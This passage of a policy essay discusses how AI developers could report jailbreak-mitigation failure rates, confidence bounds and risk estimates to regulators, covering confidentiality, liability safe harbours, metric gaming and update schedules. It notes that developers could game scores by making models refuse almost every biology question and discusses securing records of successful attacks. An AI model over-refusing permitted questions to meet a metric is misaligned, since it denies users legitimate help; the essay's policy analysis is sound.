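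Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept reports or the intended recipients could misuse them. A failure rate alone reveals fairly little. It could help attackers choose the weakest developer and decide whether to keep trying, but FAR.AI already publishes such comparisons. A record of the successful attacks would be far more dangerous, but a regulator needs that record to repeat the test.

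Kolt and colleagues would therefore give different recipients different information, even within government. A cybersecurity agency could examine the attacks, while the AI regulator could receive the counts, bounds and test conditions. The same approach can protect trade secrets, since an incident report can describe a hazardous use without disclosing how the developer trained the model.

Removing the developer's name is a weaker protection, because the choice of tests may reveal which company ran them. Kolt and colleagues suggest anonymous reports mainly for other developers and outside experts. A government that collected working attacks would also attract thieves, so its staff might do better to inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's offices.

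Some information needs to stay confidential only temporarily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend giving developers a limited time to fix a jailbreak before researchers describe it publicly. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could notify governments and other affected developers. Without a time limit, confidentiality could protect a developer from embarrassment long after it had fixed the weakness.

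### Would liability discourage testing?

A developer that records a high failure rate may create evidence against itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. Environmental and financial regulation already contain such rules, but it is difficult to decide how much protection to give. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and OpenAI later retreated from its support. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs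 from using a report as an admission of fault, but leave the developer liable for the harm itself and for false reports.

A safe harbour removes one reason to avoid testing, but it doesn't require anyone to test. Requiring developers to report an upper confidence bound on the failure rate would help. If a careful developer runs 3,000 attacks and 20 succeed, its measured failure rate is 0.7%. A careless developer that runs 30 attacks and sees no successes can report 0%. The careful developer's upper bound is just under 1%, while the careless developer's is nearly 10%, so the careful developer looks about ten times better. The law would still need to set minimum standards for the attacks, because 3,000 weak ones would also produce a low bound.

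### Would developers aim for a good score?

If a regulator judged developers only by their miss rates, they could improve their scores by refusing almost every question about biology, so the duty to disclose has to cover false alarms too. Testing with new attacks makes it harder for developers to tune a mitigation to a standard test.

Gaming is harder to prevent when an estimate depends on judgement. A risk limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company more reason to find a low risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more outside assessors, or dividing a scenario into steps and asking different people about each. If the same bias lowered the estimates for five steps by 30% each, multiplying them would give a result 83% too low. Separate assessors are less likely to share that bias if none of them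 knows what overall estimate the company needs.

### Could regulators use the figures?

Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives disclosures needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond. Few agencies have all of these. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute lacks legal powers, and the European Commission may lack testers.

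Koessler and colleagues expect that checking estimates would take considerable effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to produce estimates of their own. This is a good argument for funding regulators but a weaker one against disclosure, because a regulator without that expertise would be no better at judging descriptions. The figures could still do some harm before regulators gained the expertise, since an official might approve a model simply because its figure was below the limit.

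A regulator also needs the power to act on what it learns. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a deployed system. The law even allows a company to publish a framework that says it does essentially nothing about such risks. If California only added failure rates to the required reports, officials might learn how weak a mitigation was but be unable to order a better one.

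### Four possible duties

A legislature could require descriptions, test results with methods, bounded estimates for each mitigation, or a full probability of harm. The table compares them.

| Duty | What a regulator could decide | Main costs | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Whether a mitigation exists and covers the right products | Staff time to write and inspect | Says little about residual risk; rewards vague claims |
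| Test results with methods | Whether the tests were adequate, and what to test next | Secure records; skilled readers | Attack details could leak; developers need not commit to a figure |
| Bounded estimates for each mitigation | Whether a mitigation meets a minimum standard, and whether the developer's claim was wrong | Repeated tests by skilled attackers | Misses untested design errors; developers may aim for the metric |
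| Full probability of harm | Whether the total risk exceeds a public limit | Expert panels, risk models and independent review | False precision; hard to check; rewards optimism |

Descriptions of mitigations take little effort to write and reveal little to attackers. A regulator could use them to find a missing mitigation or penalise a false claim about one, but not to set a minimum level of reliability.

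A duty to disclose test results may be enough where the regulator has good statisticians, who could calculate failure rates from the results. Most of the extra cost to developers would come from documenting tests they already run. But a developer could submit hundreds of pages without saying which result its decision relied on, and could later deny having claimed any particular failure rate.

Bounded estimates would make the developer commit to a figure. If 20 testers each worked 40 hours at $150 an hour, testing one mitigation would cost $120,000. Testing three mitigations four times a year would cost about $1.4 million, or 0.3% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for California's strictest duties. Automated tests could be much cheaper. The disclosure duty should also require a bound for all the mitigations together, because a regulator can't safely multiply the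 separate figures.

A regulator could combine the joint bound with its own intelligence about attackers. In the example of 50 groups, the joint failure rate must be no more than 0.5% to keep the model's added damage below $20 million a year. If intelligence agencies raised their estimate to 200 groups, the regulator could tighten the requirement to 0.125% without asking the developer for a new risk assessment.

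A full probability of harm is closest to what the public wants to know, and it would let a regulator weigh the risk against the benefits. A developer could present it in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe the typical procedure, in which an independent third party reviews the case before it goes to a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. The probability would still depend on guesses about attackers and unknown failures, so false precision and motivated optimism remain serious problems.

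Bounded estimates seem the best of the four as a basis for a binding duty at present, provided developers attach the test results and methods. They are specific enough to check and depend less on guesswork than a total probability of harm. A regulator could also ask for that probability as a broad range, with reasons, and use it to find the assumptions that matter most. But requiring developers to keep it below a set limit would encourage them to choose assumptions that lower the estimate.

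### When should developers update the estimates?

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due on fixed dates around a model's release or when the model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, but a developer may change its classifier many times between reports. The developer could also delay an important change until just after a report.

A combination would probably work better. A developer could renew its full estimate every six months, and sooner if it released a more capable model, loosened a blocking threshold or learned of a serious circumvention. After smaller changes, it could run a quick test with, say, 300 new attacks. If the failure rate was still 1%, about three should succeed. Treating eight or more successful attacks as a warning would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time and detect a rise to 5% about 98% of the time.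 It would detect a rise to 2% only about a quarter of the time, so the full tests would still be necessary.

Developers should report some changes before testing how they affect the estimate. If somebody publishes a working universal jailbreak, the developer should tell the regulator within days that the old estimate no longer applies, even if it has no new one. ARI argues that a federal law should include emergency powers because standard-setting and verification may be too slow for an unexpected danger.

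### Should the public see a summary?

One reason to make the estimates public is that people outside the company bear most of the risk. Another is that outside experts may notice mistakes the regulator missed. Collman and colleagues would prefer developers to publish their numbers, but would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can recognise inadequate mitigations and halt dangerous research. Without any public figures, though, voters could not tell whether a regulator was enforcing its own limits.

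A public summary could state the type of attacker, the date of the test, a range for the failure rate, and whether the system met the regulator's standard. It could leave out the methods and any unfixed weaknesses. It could also include the jailbreak statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish. Attackers would learn little from the time a developer took to fix a jailbreak, but customers could use it to compare companies.

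In the summary, "about 5 in 1,000 test attacks succeeded" is harder to misread than "a failure rate of 0.5%", which some readers would mistake for the chance of a catastrophe.
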